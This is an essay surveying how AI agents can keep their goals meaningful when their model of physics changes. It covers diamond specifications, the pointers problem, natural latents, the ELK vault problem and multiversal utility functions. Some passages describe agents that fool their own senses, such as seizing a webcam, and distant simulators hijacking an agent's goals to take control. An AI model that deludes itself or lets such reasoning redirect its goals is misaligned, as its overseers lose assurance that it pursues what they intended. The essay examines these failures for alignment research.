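Since *r* always equals the previous value of *s*, an agent that keeps watching *s* can score 1 at every step. If it overwrites its observations, it has to predict *r* from memory, and the 1% exceptions accumulate, so its guesses would be right about 72% of the time after 70 steps and about 51% after 350. The agent therefore leaves its observations alone. This result depends on chance, because in a deterministic world an agent with an accurate model could predict *r* forever without looking. It would have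 no reason to protect its observations, though it would not gain anything by deluding itself either.

The specification could describe diamonds by their structure. The agent would look for things made of six Xs, six Ys and six Zs, each of which shares Xs with four similar things arranged around it in a tetrahedron. In current physics, the Xs are electrons, the Ys are protons and the Zs are neutrons. The description names none of these particles, so the agent could also find a match in a world where other particles played the same roles.

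Designers will find it hard to decide how strict such a description should be. This one excludes carbon atoms with seven or eight neutrons, which are carbon by the usual definition. If the designers drop the numbers, it also matches silicon, whose crystals have the same arrangement, and still looser descriptions match almost anything. The agent's model must also have the right amount of detail. An agent will find no match if its theory does not include neutrons, or if it knows about neutrons but represents the stone in a ring as a single object to save effort.

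New physics can also raise questions that the designers never considered. Someone who learns about neutrons has to decide whether carbon-14 still counts as carbon. It forms the same chemical bonds but is heavier and radioactive. Whether those differences matter depends on why the designers wanted diamonds, which a description of a diamond's structure leaves out.

### Matching a cause

Designers can point at examples of diamonds instead of describing them. Yudkowsky (2016), in *Identifying causal goal concepts from sensory data*, imagines a teacher who shows an AI system various objects and labels each as a strawberry or not. The system receives only pixels. The teacher wants it to learn that "strawberry" refers to something that caused the pixels, not to the pixels themselves. A system that learned to apply the word to the pixels would accept pictures in place of strawberries, like the agent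 that seizes its own webcam.

Yudkowsky also proposes a test in which researchers would build a system that can learn concepts at any level of its causal model, from its sense data upwards, and can fool its own senses. They would then check whether it pursues the external version of its goal instead of fooling its senses.

Pointing has an advantage over description when the physics is unknown. Whatever the world is made of, something caused the training pictures, so the agent can look for that cause without any mention of protons. But every picture of a diamond has many causes, including the stone, the lamp, the camera and the person who put the stone on the table. The teacher can vary the lamps and the people until only the stones are common to all the examples, but this does not settle what the stones have in common. If the remaining candidates would lead to different plans, asking the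 programmers which one they meant seems safer than pursuing a weighted mixture.

The agent also has to identify the causes correctly. AIXI-atomic, which could believe only in classical atoms, came to attribute its webcam images to a giant computer. An agent with a much wider range of hypotheses might reach a similar conclusion if somebody gave it reason to.

### Distant simulators

Yudkowsky describes how this could happen in *Distant superintelligences can coerce the most probable environment of your AI*, also called *probable environment hacking*. He credits the argument to Paul Christiano and a less general precursor to Rolf Nelson.

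A distant superintelligence could run many simulations of agents like the one with the diamond goal. The agent cannot tell whether it is an original or a copy. If it believes that there are a million copies for every original, it may conclude that it is almost certainly a copy, and that the most probable cause of its pictures is a computer that the superintelligence controls. If the agent's goal refers to the causes of its pictures, the superintelligence can change what the goal refers to, and so influence what the agent does. The original agent reasons in the same way as the copies, so it behaves as they do. By running these simulations, the superintelligence might gain control of everything that the original could ever reach.

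No signal has to pass between the agent and the superintelligence, because the damage comes from the agent's own model of the superintelligence. The superintelligence would do even better if the agent expected simulations that the superintelligence never ran. *Probable environment hacking* gives conditions under which the scheme should work by default. The agent must reason about where its sense data come from. It must expect distant superintelligences to care about its part of the universe, and to choose as if their decisions determined its predictions of them. It must also have goals that can be redirected by changing its beliefs about its surroundings. Suggested safeguards include keeping the agent from thinking about distant superintelligences at all, and making drastic actions depend on a direct input, such as a switch that the programmers press, as well as on the agent's beliefs.

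*The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* takes a related argument from Christiano about the Solomonoff measure. *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* illustrates it with two universes. Predictoria contains an agent that uses this measure to predict its observations, while Adversaria has simple laws and contains simulators who run a massive number of simulations. The hypothesis that the agent is in one of these simulations has to specify Adversaria's laws and the simulation's position. If both universes have the same laws, this hypothesis and the true one, that the agent is in Predictoria, need equally many bits for the laws. Their relative weight then depends on how many more bits one needs than the other to locate the agent's observations. If the simulators managed to put their output in a place that takes 10 fewer bits to specify, the simulation hypothesis would get 1,024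 times the weight of the true one.

That example comes from a critic who had earlier published a rebuttal of the argument but reconsidered after Wei Dai replied. Other critics still object that nobody has calculated the complexities and that intuition is a poor guide to them. This objection is fair, but it also counts against confidently dismissing the argument.

An agent that soon learns the result of every important decision, and has time to recover from its mistakes, can discard hypotheses that mislead it. But simulators could make their simulations match reality until the agent faced a decision whose result it would learn too late. Waiting might not expose them, because they could end each simulation some time after interfering and start another from the real history.

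The problem is most direct for cause matching, because the simulators become the cause that the goal refers to. It also affects description matching, because an agent that counts structures of a certain kind will count them in whichever world it considers probable, and someone who can influence those probabilities can influence what the agent does.

### The pointers problem

Both methods assume that the designers know which thing they want the agent to find. Wentworth (2020), in *The Pointers Problem*, argues that knowing this is the hard part. People's values concern trees, cars and other people, which are latent variables in their models of the world, meaning that people infer them from observations without observing them directly. Sense data do not fully determine these variables. For example, even an ideal reasoner could not deduce the position of every atom in a tree from a video of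 it.

Wentworth describes a tension between two plausible claims. People want others to be happy, not just to look happy, so their values must concern the actual world. Yet people had values long before they knew about quantum fields, so their values cannot take complete physical states as inputs. The inputs seem to be variables in a person's model of the world, though the person cares about what is true outside that model. The pointers problem is to work out what in the world, or in another agent's model, corresponds to these variables, and what "corresponds" means.

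Ignoring the difference between the variables and people's estimates of them can be disastrous. Wentworth imagines an AI system that shows people pictures from possible worlds, some of which contain a genocide, and asks them to rank the worlds. People rank a world low if the pictures happen to include mass graves, but often they don't notice the genocide. The system concludes that people want genocide to be kept out of the news. Asking them to rank the system's actions instead would help only if they could predict what the actions would do. Some actions might not even fit into their model of the world, as genetic engineering would not have fitted into a premodern one.

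A system that adopts people's own model to avoid such mistakes will make bad predictions wherever that model is wrong. If it uses a better model, the things people value may not appear in it. For example, someone might want ghosts to be happy, but the better model has no ghosts. Tegmark raises the same difficulty about souls. Wentworth reaches a more hopeful conclusion about trees. The concept of a tree refers to a pattern that occurs in many places on Earth, and examining one tree probably gives information about others. An alien with a radically different model could discover the same pattern because the pattern helps with prediction.

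Demski (2021), in *The Pointers Problem: Clarifications/Variations*, discusses depression as a case between trees, which exist, and ghosts, which do not. People talk about depression as if it were one hidden condition that causes various symptoms, but many psychologists think it is a group of problems that reinforce one another. An AI system that understood all these links, and had no single variable for depression, should be able to help people better than they can help themselves. But it could also go wrong by trying to convince everyone that depression had been cured, or by falling back on people's less accurate model.

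Demski doubts that a good translation between the two models always exists, and wants a system to fail gracefully when there isn't one. Instead of translating, the system could use whichever model people believe tracks the things they care about. For example, a patient may trust an outstanding psychiatrist to judge depression better than the patient can, even without understanding the psychiatrist's theory. This proposal judges models partly by people's own views about what counts as better tracking. That seems right, but the proposal works only if people have such views. Someone whose whole morality rested on the happiness of ancestral ghosts might not trust any immediate reaction to learning that the ghosts don't exist. They might keep the old rules, drop every rule the ghosts had justified, or try to work out which rules would have seemed right anyway.

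### Natural latents

The theorem of Wentworth and Lorell about two agents with the same predictions gives a condition under which a counterpart must exist. Call the agents Alice and Bob, the two sets of observations X₁ and X₂, and the latent variable that an agent uses to explain the connection between them Λ. The theorem uses these conditions:

- **Mediation:** once Λ is known, X₁ gives no further information about X₂. In symbols, P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) × P(X₂ | Λ).
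- **Redundancy:** either set is enough on its own to determine Λ. In symbols, Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂) for some functions f₁ and f₂.

A variable that meets both conditions is a natural latent. Suppose someone tosses a trick coin, which has either two heads or two tails, in two batches. The type of coin is a natural latent because any toss in either batch reveals it, and once it is known, one batch gives no further information about the other.

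The main result is that any variable that satisfies mediation determines any variable that satisfies redundancy. Anything that can be worked out from either X₁ or X₂ alone is information the two sets share. A mediating variable accounts for everything they share, so it must contain that information too. Bob's variable is a mediator by assumption, so if Alice's is a natural latent, his determines hers. For example, Bob might have a variable for the coin's type and manufacturer together, and Alice's variable can be worked out from it.

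The converse explains why redundancy is necessary. Bob can use X₁ itself as a latent variable, since X₁ gives no further information about X₂ once X₁ is known. Alice's variable is then a function of Bob's only if X₁ determines it. Bob could also use X₂, so X₂ must determine it too.

Few real quantities meet the conditions exactly, so Wentworth and Lorell also prove a version that allows for errors. In their example, Carol tosses a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times, notes which side came up more often and then does the same with another 1,000 tosses. All biases are equally likely beforehand. The batches are independent given the bias, so the bias satisfies mediation exactly. The majority side nearly satisfies redundancy. The first batch determines its own majority side, while the second leaves an average uncertainty of 0.058 bits about it, mainly because the bias may be close to one half. (The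 result of a fair toss has an uncertainty of 1 bit.)

The theorem then guarantees that the bias determines the majority side with an average uncertainty of at most 2 × 0.058, or about 0.12 bits. The actual uncertainty is about 0.04 bits, well below this bound. Batch size matters a great deal, because one toss gives little information about a coin's bias, while a thousand tosses locate a bias near one half to within about three percentage points.

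Diamond looks like a good candidate for a natural latent. Someone can identify the material from any sizable chip of a stone, and after that, the exact arrangement of atoms in one chip reveals little about the arrangement in another. The total amount of diamond is a poorer candidate, because half of a mine does not determine how much diamond is in the other half. So the theorem may help an agent carry the category over to a new model, but the agent still has to count the diamond there.

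The theorem guarantees that Bob's variable determines Alice's, but not that anyone can find the function that connects them. Wentworth and Lorell note that people who want to communicate still have to work out which words refer to which natural latents.

For worlds with different laws, the most important assumption is that Alice and Bob make the same predictions. This fits cases where two theories correctly describe the same observations, such as when a scientist replaces one theory with another, or when an agent is unsure which of two theories underlies the diamonds it has already seen. The theorem does not apply to a comparison between a world of quantum fields and the Game of Life, because observations in the two worlds need not agree. Alice and Bob would not have a common X₁ and X₂.

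### Whether physical theories share their categories

The theorem's conditions are precise, but the theorem doesn't establish that the things people care about usually meet them. Wentworth and Lorell offer some evidence that they do. Babies learn new words from a handful of examples, so they must have worked out most of the possible meanings before they hear the words. Researchers have found apparent representations of human concepts in neural networks, and can merge parts of different networks with some success.

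A critique from 2026 accepts the mathematics but disputes this further claim. Current AI systems learn from photographs and texts that people made about things that interest people, which may be why the systems form similar concepts. A system that learned only from simulations of quantum mechanics might have no category for chairs. This reasonably explains the evidence from neural networks, but it does not explain why people's concepts work so well for prediction, which Wentworth emphasizes about trees.

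The critique's main argument is that physical theories do not always reduce neatly to deeper ones, so concepts cannot always be carried down from one level to the next. Even the standard example of a successful reduction, from thermodynamics to the statistics of particles, involves choices that the particles do not determine. To define the entropy of a classical gas, physicists divide the possible states into cells and count the cells that fit what they can measure. Cells of a different size give a different entropy, so an agent that valued low entropy would need to know which cells its designers had in mind.

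Other links between theories are just as untidy. In Newton's mechanics, mass is conserved, additive and the same for every observer. No quantity in relativity has all three properties. Rest mass is the same for every observer, but the rest mass of a system is not simply the sum of the rest masses of its parts, while relativistic mass depends on the observer's motion. Mathematicians even had to rewrite Newton's theory in terms of curved spacetime before they could show rigorously that general relativity turns into Newtonian gravity for slow objects and weak fields.

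These examples make it unlikely that every quantity in an old theory has exactly one successor. They are weaker evidence against natural latents, because a natural latent does not need a neat definition in terms of a deeper theory. According to the critique, for example, temperature has no single microscopic basis, since a gas of molecules and a gas of light have quite different constituents. But the temperature of either gas can be inferred from any sizable portion of it, as redundancy requires. The critique is stronger for quantities like entropy and mass, where the new theory has several candidate successors and prediction alone does not determine which one the designers wanted.

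### Extending answers from easy cases to hard ones

Designers might hope to avoid these difficulties by using machine learning. In 2021 the Alignment Research Center published a problem about a vault with a diamond in it. A program called the predictor learns to forecast what the vault's cameras will show, and its internal states may reflect whether the diamond is really there. The designers want another program, the reporter, to read those states and report whether the diamond is in the vault. People can supply correct answers only for easy cases.

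Researchers working on the problem defined an automated ontology identifier as a method that finds a reporter from such answers and guarantees two things. The reporter never outputs "yes" when the true answer is "no", though it may output "no" when the true answer is "yes". It also correctly outputs "yes" in at least one case outside the easy set.

Designers could extend these modest-sounding guarantees by applying the method repeatedly. Since every new "yes" is certain to be correct, they can add it to the training answers, train another predictor and find a reporter that goes at least one case further. If they can always find a predictor that computes something useful for the next case, the process would continue until it answered every case correctly. The researchers did not prove that it would get that far, or claim to have shown that such methods are impossible. But they found the implication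 suspicious, because extending a concept to very unfamiliar cases seems to require knowing why people care about it.

In one example, a surgical robot turns a pet dog into its mirror image, down to the molecules. The dog's organs all work, but it starves because it cannot digest any food on Earth. Moving or rotating the dog would have been harmless, and so would mirroring a diamond. A reporter that learned "healthy" from ordinary dogs would have to distinguish this change from the harmless ones, even though none of its training answers were about values.

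Critics replied that the argument includes too many cases because it assumes each one has a true answer. That is doubtful if someone has ground the diamond to dust and left the dust in the vault. In such a case, a reporter could output "ambiguous", and a planner could choose plans that keep the diamond unambiguously safe. On this view, the method could be repeated until it reached some larger set of clear cases and would stop there, without needing a complete theory of human values. The original researchers answered that knowing where to stop requires knowledge of people's values, as the dog example shows.

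The critics seem right that the argument does not rule out useful methods for vaults, but their solution is less helpful to an agent that does not know its physics. A planner can choose not to grind up the diamond, but no plan changes whether its world ever contained carbon, so ambiguity in the laws of physics affects every plan it could choose.

### Worlds where nothing matches

Hibbard acknowledges that the approach cannot work in arbitrary environments, but expects it to work for agents that people design for the physical world. When designers know an environment completely, as with chess, they can write the utility function directly in terms of it. When they know something about it, as with the physical world, they can write specifications and expect the agent to find things that match them. When they know nothing about it, a model-based utility function is impossible.

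Hibbard replies that every other approach has the same problem. Designers who know nothing about an environment cannot write a sensible function of its observations either. A reward signal also requires such knowledge, though it appears not to, because the existence of an accurate signal of what the agent should do is itself a substantial fact about the environment. This is a good defence against someone who prefers rewards, but it does not supply a value for a world in which the search fails.

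Hibbard says that if a specification matches nothing, the agent may fail or may keep learning in case it finds a match. If it keeps choosing actions while it learns, it must assign that world some utility. A search that returns zero whenever it finds no diamonds makes the agent act as if the world did not exist, just as constant utility did for AIXI-atomic. To do better, the designers would need a utility function that already applies to worlds that contain nothing recognizable.

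## Values defined over all programs or all mathematical structures

Designers could avoid searches that find nothing matching the agent's values by defining its utility function over a domain that already contains every world the agent might inhabit, such as all programs or all mathematical structures. The agent would then learn from new physics which part of the domain its actions affect, and no discovery could leave its goal undefined. However, the utility function would have to cover worlds with no matter, and perhaps no space or time.

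### A decision-maker inside mathematics

In a mailing list message, *proper behavior for a mathematical substructure*, Dai (2006) describes an ideal decision-maker that is itself a mathematical structure. It identifies the structure that corresponds to itself at that moment, then all the larger structures that contain it. It decides which of these it cares about, works out the consequences of each option in each of them, and takes the option whose consequences it prefers overall.

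The procedure does not require knowing which structures exist physically. A decision-maker that belonged to many structures could not tell which ones existed, and even if it could, Dai saw no reason it would have to be indifferent to the others.

Brent Meeker, another member of the list, objected that the decision-maker seemed to be both part of a structure and outside it, making choices. Dai replied that it only looks that way because a decision-maker cannot deduce its own decisions in advance. If there were a method for doing so, someone could build a machine that applied the method to itself and then did the opposite of what it predicted. A decision-maker can therefore learn its decision only by making it. Bruno Marchal doubted that anyone could carry out even the first step, and thought that infinitely many structures would contain any given decision-maker. Dai had already allowed that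 the steps might be impossible for human beings and offered them only as an ideal. The crucial step for an agent's values is deciding which structures to care about, and the message gives no guidance on that.

### The world as a program

Wei Dai's *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009), which started updateless decision theory, turns the ideal into the outline of a program. The program, S, receives a string of bits X containing all its memories and sense data, and has to choose an output Y. Any program that calls S with input X will receive Y, so the choice determines how all those programs continue. It also affects programs that never call S but contain a different subroutine that always gives the same answers as S.

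Dai views a physical universe as one of these programs, with S running somewhere inside it. A preference about the universe, for instance that it should contain many diamonds, becomes a preference about how a program runs. Since the designers do not know which program corresponds to their universe, they have to specify preferences for all the candidates, P₁, P₂, P₃ and so on. The utility function applies to lists of the form ⟨E₁, E₂, E₃, …⟩, where E₁ is the execution history of P₁ (everything that happens as P₁ runs), E₂ is the history of P₂, and so on. For each possible output Y, the machine estimates how probable each list would be if it gave that output. It then gives the output with the highest value of

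sum over all lists of *P*<sub>Y</sub>(⟨E₁, E₂, E₃, …⟩) × *U*(⟨E₁, E₂, E₃, …⟩)

The machine cannot fully work out what the programs will do, so the probabilities in this formula represent its uncertainty about mathematics, not about which physics is true.

In the earlier choice between a mine and a laboratory, theories A and B would each become a program. If the agent's preferences about one program do not depend on what happens in the other, it can give each program a weight and add up the weighted utilities of their histories. The weights 0.7 and 0.3 then work as before, and the utility function has to supply the missing values for B. Some preferences over lists cannot be expressed as such a sum. For example, someone might want at least one world to contain diamonds and not care how many do. Diamonds in B's world would then matter only if A's world had none.

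A machine of this kind never discards a world because of evidence it has seen, but it still learns. *Towards a New Decision Theory* gives the example of an urn with five red and five white balls. Before each draw, the machine states a probability that the next ball will be red, and its score rises with the probability it gave to the actual colour. It looks for the rule with the best average score over all the orders in which the balls could come out. After one red ball, that rule gives red a probability of 4/9, as Bayes's rule does. In the same way, a machine that has seen the results of quantum experiments can usually ignore the programs that would never have shown it those results. It would not end up like AIXI-atomic, the agent that could believe only in classical atoms, because its list included programs for quantum worlds from the beginning.

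Dai's proposal supplies a domain for the utility function that no new physics can overturn, but the designers still have to write the function. The machine will serve them only if they faithfully translate their preferences about the physical world into preferences about programs. Dai lists this translation as one of two major open problems, along with how to reason about mathematics that one cannot fully compute. The translation raises all the earlier difficulties with maps, descriptions and causes again.

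### From programs to all of mathematics

Dai then widens the utility function's domain to the Level IV multiverse, Tegmark's collection of all mathematical structures. The function might apply to combinations of statements in a formal set theory. A machine with such a function would try to "optimize" all of mathematics, or at least the parts that depend logically on its decisions and that it can reason about. It would not try to optimize facts that no choice affects, such as whether seven is a prime number.

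*Towards a New Decision Theory* gives two reasons for making Level IV the default. Nobody can rule out that all mathematical structures exist physically, as Tegmark believes, and people may care about some structures directly, whether or not they exist physically. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, in *This review of Max Tegmark’s book also occurs infinitely often*, calls Tegmark's hypothesis "devoid of content". If he is right, it is hard to see how an agent could assign the hypothesis a probability, and the first reason no longer supports making Level IV the default. But Level IV would still be useful as a list of worlds that might be the actual one.

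A more practical worry is that nobody knows exactly what the list contains. One participant in later discussions, who believed that reality consists of all possible mathematical structures, admitted that they wouldn't know their own preferences until someone settled what that phrase means. An ontological crisis, which this domain was meant to prevent, could still occur if mathematicians revised their idea of a structure.

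Another participant doubted that there is a unique way to extend human goals to such a domain. Human decision-making evolved where there was a single, obvious reality, so there may be many equally good extensions, each recommending different actions. The reply was that people can think about many things besides the real world, and that evolution is unlikely to have limited their concern to exactly what is real. This explains how someone could care about abstract structures, but it doesn't show that there is one correct way to do so.

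### Histories, theories and impossible worlds

Dai later debated the choice of domain with another decision theorist from the same online community, who objected that histories of the universe are a poor basis for preferences because nobody will ever know the true laws with certainty. Dai answered that if the multiverse consists of all possible programs running, its laws are certain and we are unsure only about which programs contain us. Dai thought researchers already had a reasonable grasp of that problem.

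This answer is fair but limited. It turns ignorance of the laws into ignorance of one's place in the multiverse, which is easier for a utility function to handle. The colleague did not think simply positing such a multiverse was a meaningful way to proceed. Dai also conceded that a ranking of all lists of histories would be infinitely long if written out, so it would need a compressed form, and that it seemed useless for working out how to merge different people's preferences.

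The colleague had also once thought preferences were about programs, but later came to treat the consequences of an action as a logical theory made up of everything that follows from assuming the agent takes it. Many mathematical structures that satisfy a theory are not programs, and the concepts people care about may not refer to programs at all. There may be no general way to translate preferences stated in such concepts into preferences about programs. The agent would have to work out what it could while making decisions, since some answers might be impossible to compute.

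With this change, it becomes hard to make sense of the options an agent rejects. Suppose a program pays an agent 10 if it outputs 1, and 5 if it outputs 2. The agent is also a program, so its output is a mathematical fact, like the thousandth digit of π. If it does output 1, the statement "the agent outputs 2" contradicts mathematics and is true in no structure. The agent seems to be comparing the one consistent possibility with a logically impossible world. Ordinary logic does not help, because a contradiction implies every statement, including the statement that output 2 would have paid a million. The colleague regarded this as the real mystery about the domain of preference.

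*Intelligence Metrics with Naturalized Induction using UDT*, which Vanessa Kosoy posted under the pseudonym Squark, offers a way around the mystery for agents with limited computing power. If we tossed a coin for every statement to decide whether it counts as true, and kept only the results that contain no contradiction with a proof of at most *D* steps or symbols, a statement's probability at depth *D* would be the share of those results in which it is true. An option's value is the expected utility given that the agent chooses it, calculated at the greatest depth at which nothing rules the choice out.

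In the example, a short proof shows that output 2 would yield 5. A proof that the agent does not output 2 is much longer, because it has to follow the agent's whole calculation. If the analysis stops at a depth between the two, the agent correctly compares 10 with 5. The method therefore depends on the agent's choice being much harder to deduce than the consequences of its options, which is true in simple cases. One reader wondered whether stopping the analysis just before the decisive proof would cause problems elsewhere.

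### The glider maximizer

The most detailed example of a utility function for all worlds comes from Kosoy's *Anatomy of Multiversal Utility Functions*. It concerns the agent from the Game of Life that values gliders. At first, the agent's utility function applies only to histories of the Game of Life:

*U*(history) = sum over all ticks *t* of β<sup>*t*</sup> × (number of gliders at tick *t*)

The constant β is between 0 and 1, so gliders count for less at later time steps. With β = 0.9, a glider that exists from the start and lasts forever is worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10. The count covers only the cells that the agent could ever influence.

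Kosoy then "releases" the agent from the Game of Life, so it no longer assumes that its world follows the game's rules. Instead, it looks for appearances of the game in whatever universe it inhabits and tries to increase the number of gliders in them. The construction has three parts.

1. Every possible world is an infinite binary sequence, weighted by the Solomonoff measure.
2. A fixed encoding *f* matches each sequence with exactly one pattern of cells switching on and off over time. The patterns do not have to obey the rules of the game.
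3. The new utility function decodes a sequence into a pattern, rewards the gliders in the parts that obey the rules and subtracts a penalty for every cell that breaks them.

In symbols, the utility of a sequence is in effect

sum over all ticks *t* of β<sup>*t*</sup> × (*g*<sub>*t*</sub> − *c* × *b*<sub>*t*</sub>)

where *g*<sub>*t*</sub> is the number of gliders in the lawful parts at tick *t*, *b*<sub>*t*</sub> is the number of rule-breaking cells, and *c* is a positive constant.

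One reader asked how such a function could recognize a Game of Life running on an ordinary computer. It can because the sequences are the outputs of programs, not records of what the agent sees, as they would be for AIXI. Suppose a program *P* produces a complete description of our universe, and a second program *h* reads the computer's memory out of that description and writes the cells in *f*'s input format. A program that runs *P* and then *h* outputs one of the weighted sequences. The agent is part of the universe that *P* describes, so its choices affect what the computer does and therefore how many gliders the sequence contains.

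The weight of a game depends on how easy it is to find. If *P* takes 1,000 bits and *h* takes 300, the combined program has a weight of about 2<sup>−1300</sup>. The factor 2<sup>−1000</sup> applies to everything in this universe, so it doesn't affect how the agent compares plans there. But if another computer stores its cells in a scrambled form that takes 320 bits to read out, a glider on that computer counts about a millionth as much.

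The size of the penalty, *c* per wrong cell, is also a choice. If the computer's operator pastes a glider into an empty part of the grid, five cells are on that should be off, which brings a penalty of 5*c* at that tick. From the next tick on, the glider obeys the rules, and with β = 0.9 its future is worth 9. The agent therefore welcomes the pasted glider if *c* is below 1.8 and objects to it if *c* is above 1.8. The original goal does not determine *c*, because nobody could paste anything into the original world.

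Kosoy expects a good description of human preferences to have a similar form. People have an "innate" model of reality, partly genetic and partly acquired in early childhood, that describes the world mostly in terms of people, their emotions and their interactions. An agent with the corresponding utility function would care about anything that a short program can decode into that model, including biological people and accurate simulations of human brains.

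This picture is attractive because it explains how the same values could apply to very different substrates. However, the Game of Life has one exact rule, so anyone can check whether a cell breaks it. Nobody has written down the innate human model, and its regularities have exceptions, such as people often laughing when they are unhappy. A utility function that penalized every departure from the model might penalize ordinary human life, while one that tolerated departures might accept crude imitations of people. The construction shows what form Dai's faithful translation could take, but someone would still have to do the translation.

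### An earlier design with one trusted model

*Intelligence Metrics with Naturalized Induction using UDT* had tried a more modest design, in which the designers start with their best model of the universe, including the machine they are building, and define utility in that model's terms. The machine trusts the model only to a limited extent. Each hypothesis *H* about the world gets the weight

2<sup>−(length of *H* in bits)</sup> × (1 − e<sup>−*t*(*H*)/*t*</sup>)

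where *t*(*H*) is how long the hypothesis agrees with the designers' model, and *t* is roughly how long they expect the model to hold. With *t* set to 100 steps, a hypothesis that agrees with the model forever keeps all of its usual weight. One that departs from it after 100 steps keeps about 63%, and one that departs after 10 steps keeps about 10%. Zero trust is not an option, because designers cannot program a machine without at least a guess about how it works.

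The drawback is that the goal is still defined in terms of the original model. If that model does not allow for the machine's destruction, the machine has an ontological crisis when it discovers that it can be destroyed, and it is not obvious what it will do next. The later design with binary sequences drops the privileged model to avoid such surprises, but it still needs a fixed encoding.

### What a discovered physics changes

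No agent can compute an average over all binary sequences. In *The Role of Physics in UDT*, the sequel to the post about gliders, Squark (2015) explains how learning some physics simplifies the task. Suppose the agent's observations lead it to a theory *T*. To give probabilities for whole histories, *T* needs laws of change and a probability for each starting state. In a theory of the Game of Life, for example, each cell could start in a random state.

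Replacing the average over all sequences with an average over the histories that *T* allows, and treating the contribution of all other worlds as a constant, gives the wrong answer, because the theory and the utility function may encode the same history differently. If the theory lists the cells row by row and the utility function reads them in a spiral, a grid full of gliders will decode into a jumble of cells that break the rules.

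Squark repairs the approximation by adding a collection of short, fast programs *r* that rewrite a history from one format into another:

expected utility ≈ constant + sum over *r* of 2<sup>−(length of *r*)</sup> × (average of *U*(*r*(*x*)) over the histories *x* that *T* allows)

If the theory and the utility function both describe the Game of Life, the program that converts one format into the other will contribute most to the differences between policies. The programs have to be fast because the agent's computing power is limited. An agent that has estimated an unknown number can estimate twice that number just as well, since doubling takes almost no work. Its estimates also carry over through quick changes of format, but not through rewritings that would take it years to compute.

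This is a more general version of de Blanc's translation. De Blanc chooses a single translation, while Squark adds up all of them and gives the simpler ones more weight. The difference matters in the sealed vault example, where de Blanc's method could not distinguish the diamond from the glass copy. Suppose the translation that swaps the two states takes five more bits to specify than the one that leaves them alone. It then gets 1/32 as much weight, so the agent values one state 32 times as much as the other.

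Which state the weights favour depends on the order in which the new theory happens to list the states. If glass is listed first, where diamond used to be, the agent mostly values glass. The weights break the tie, but that is no reason to think the choice is correct.

Squark acknowledges that the method does not yet include a bridge rule.

### What the choice of encoding can hide

The glider maximizer's utility function depends on the encoding *f*, and many encodings are possible. One might use 1 for on cells and 0 for off cells, and another might do the reverse. A third might turn each cell on or off according to whether the sequence so far contains an odd or even number of 1s. According to *Anatomy of Multiversal Utility Functions*, the choice has only a marginal effect. Replacing *f* with another encoding changes the weights of worlds by a factor of at most about 2<sup>*K*</sup>, where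 *K* is the length of the shortest program that converts between the two.

A critic pointed out that 2<sup>*K*</sup> is large, since a conversion program of just 20 bits allows a factor of about a million. Researchers accept such factors when they use the Solomonoff measure for prediction, because evidence corrects a bad starting weight after at most about *K* mistakes, but evidence cannot correct a utility. Kosoy replied that the choice of universal machine produces factors of about the same size, and that these become negligible for agents with a lot of evidence.

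The critic's argument is stronger. An agent can learn from evidence that its universe contains two computers running the Game of Life, and exactly how each stores its cells. But if *f* happens to make the second computer's format ten bits harder to read, the agent will give up 1,000 gliders there to gain one on the first. It could know everything about both machines and still make this trade, because the trade doesn't depend on a factual mistake.

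The critic also suggested that designers could hide a silly property in the encoding, so that the decoded pattern contained gliders only if the universe had that property. Kosoy answered that *f* cannot create or destroy information, because it matches patterns and sequences one to one. Whatever the encoding, some programs will produce gliders and others won't. The critic then proposed a subtler trick, which relies on the fact that an agent with limited information can never tell exactly which history it is in. For almost any silly action, there are histories in which that action produces gliders, and an encoding could give those histories the short programs and therefore most of the weight. That encoding would not need to be much longer than a description of the silly behaviour itself.

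Kosoy accepted this, but added that someone could produce the same behaviour by choosing a strange universal machine, which would have to be about as complicated as the encoding. The glider maximizer is therefore not especially vulnerable to this trick. This is only partly reassuring, because the choice of machine is also unsettled. In the same discussion, Kosoy suggested that perhaps only the product of a world's weight and its utility is meaningful. If so, choosing an encoding would be part of choosing the agent's values, and designers would have to take as much care over it as over the gliders.

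### Gliders in every world

Any world contains gliders under a sufficiently contrived decoding. For example, a program could turn a list of the positions of the molecules in a rock into a grid full of gliders. *Anatomy of Multiversal Utility Functions* notes a slight resemblance to the "dust theory" of the novelist Greg Egan, in which scattered events anywhere can make up a mind if one reads them in the right order. The agent considers all such decodings, but gives long ones very little weight. If the program for the rock has to specify a pattern of 1,000 cells one by one, the gliders come from the program, and their weight is about 2<sup>−1000</sup> relative to a pattern that the world itself supplies.

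Another reason most contrived decodings are harmless is that they add the same amount to the value of every plan. The gliders "in" the rock, for example, are there whatever the agent does. Only decodings that depend on the agent's choices can affect how it ranks its plans.

Some short decodings do depend on the agent's actions, however. One such program simulates our universe, checks whether the agent's left arm is up, and prints a lawful grid full of gliders if it is and an empty grid if it isn't. This program may be no longer than one that reads cells out of a computer's memory, and it produces far more gliders. Under this decoding, the agent should raise its arm. A program that prints gliders when the arm is down has nearly the same length, so the two roughly cancel. But if one is even slightly shorter, the remaining difference could exceed the value of a few real gliders on a real computer.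 The complexity weights therefore make absurd decodings count for less, but they don't guarantee that sensible ones determine what the agent does.

Decodings also change how much the agent cares about the far future. Any sequence also appears in the collection with its beginning cut off, so the far future of one world is the opening of another. With β = 0.9, the utility function alone multiplies the value of a glider at tick one million by about 10<sup>−45,757</sup>, which makes it negligible. But specifying a typical starting point near one million takes only about 30 bits, so a world that begins there has about a billionth of the original world's weight. The agent will therefore care about that glider far more than its utility function suggests, and designers who wanted a short-sighted agent would not get one this way.

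### Worlds that no program can produce

The Solomonoff measure covers only what programs can produce, but mathematics also contains structures that no program can compute. One commenter on *Anatomy of Multiversal Utility Functions* thought that a utility function for all possible worlds should cover at least some of these structures. One could replace the universal machine with a hypothetical device that can solve problems no computer can, but the commenter knew of no way to make an agent care about every mathematical structure.

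Kosoy replied that the agent is a program and cannot evaluate uncomputable hypotheses directly. Kosoy and the commenter discussed an alien artifact that seems to be a halting oracle, a device that correctly tells whether any given program will eventually stop, which no computer can do for all programs. The agent can check some of the artifact's answers by finding proofs from the standard axioms of set theory. If the artifact always agreed with those proofs, Kosoy would conclude that it searches for such proofs itself. The commenter asked about an artifact that always answered within a fixed time and gave sensible answers even where the standard axioms don't decide the question. Kosoy would then suspect that it used a stronger set of axioms. The commenter answered that any fixed set of axioms leaves some cases undecided, so an agent could rule out every simple set with enough tests.

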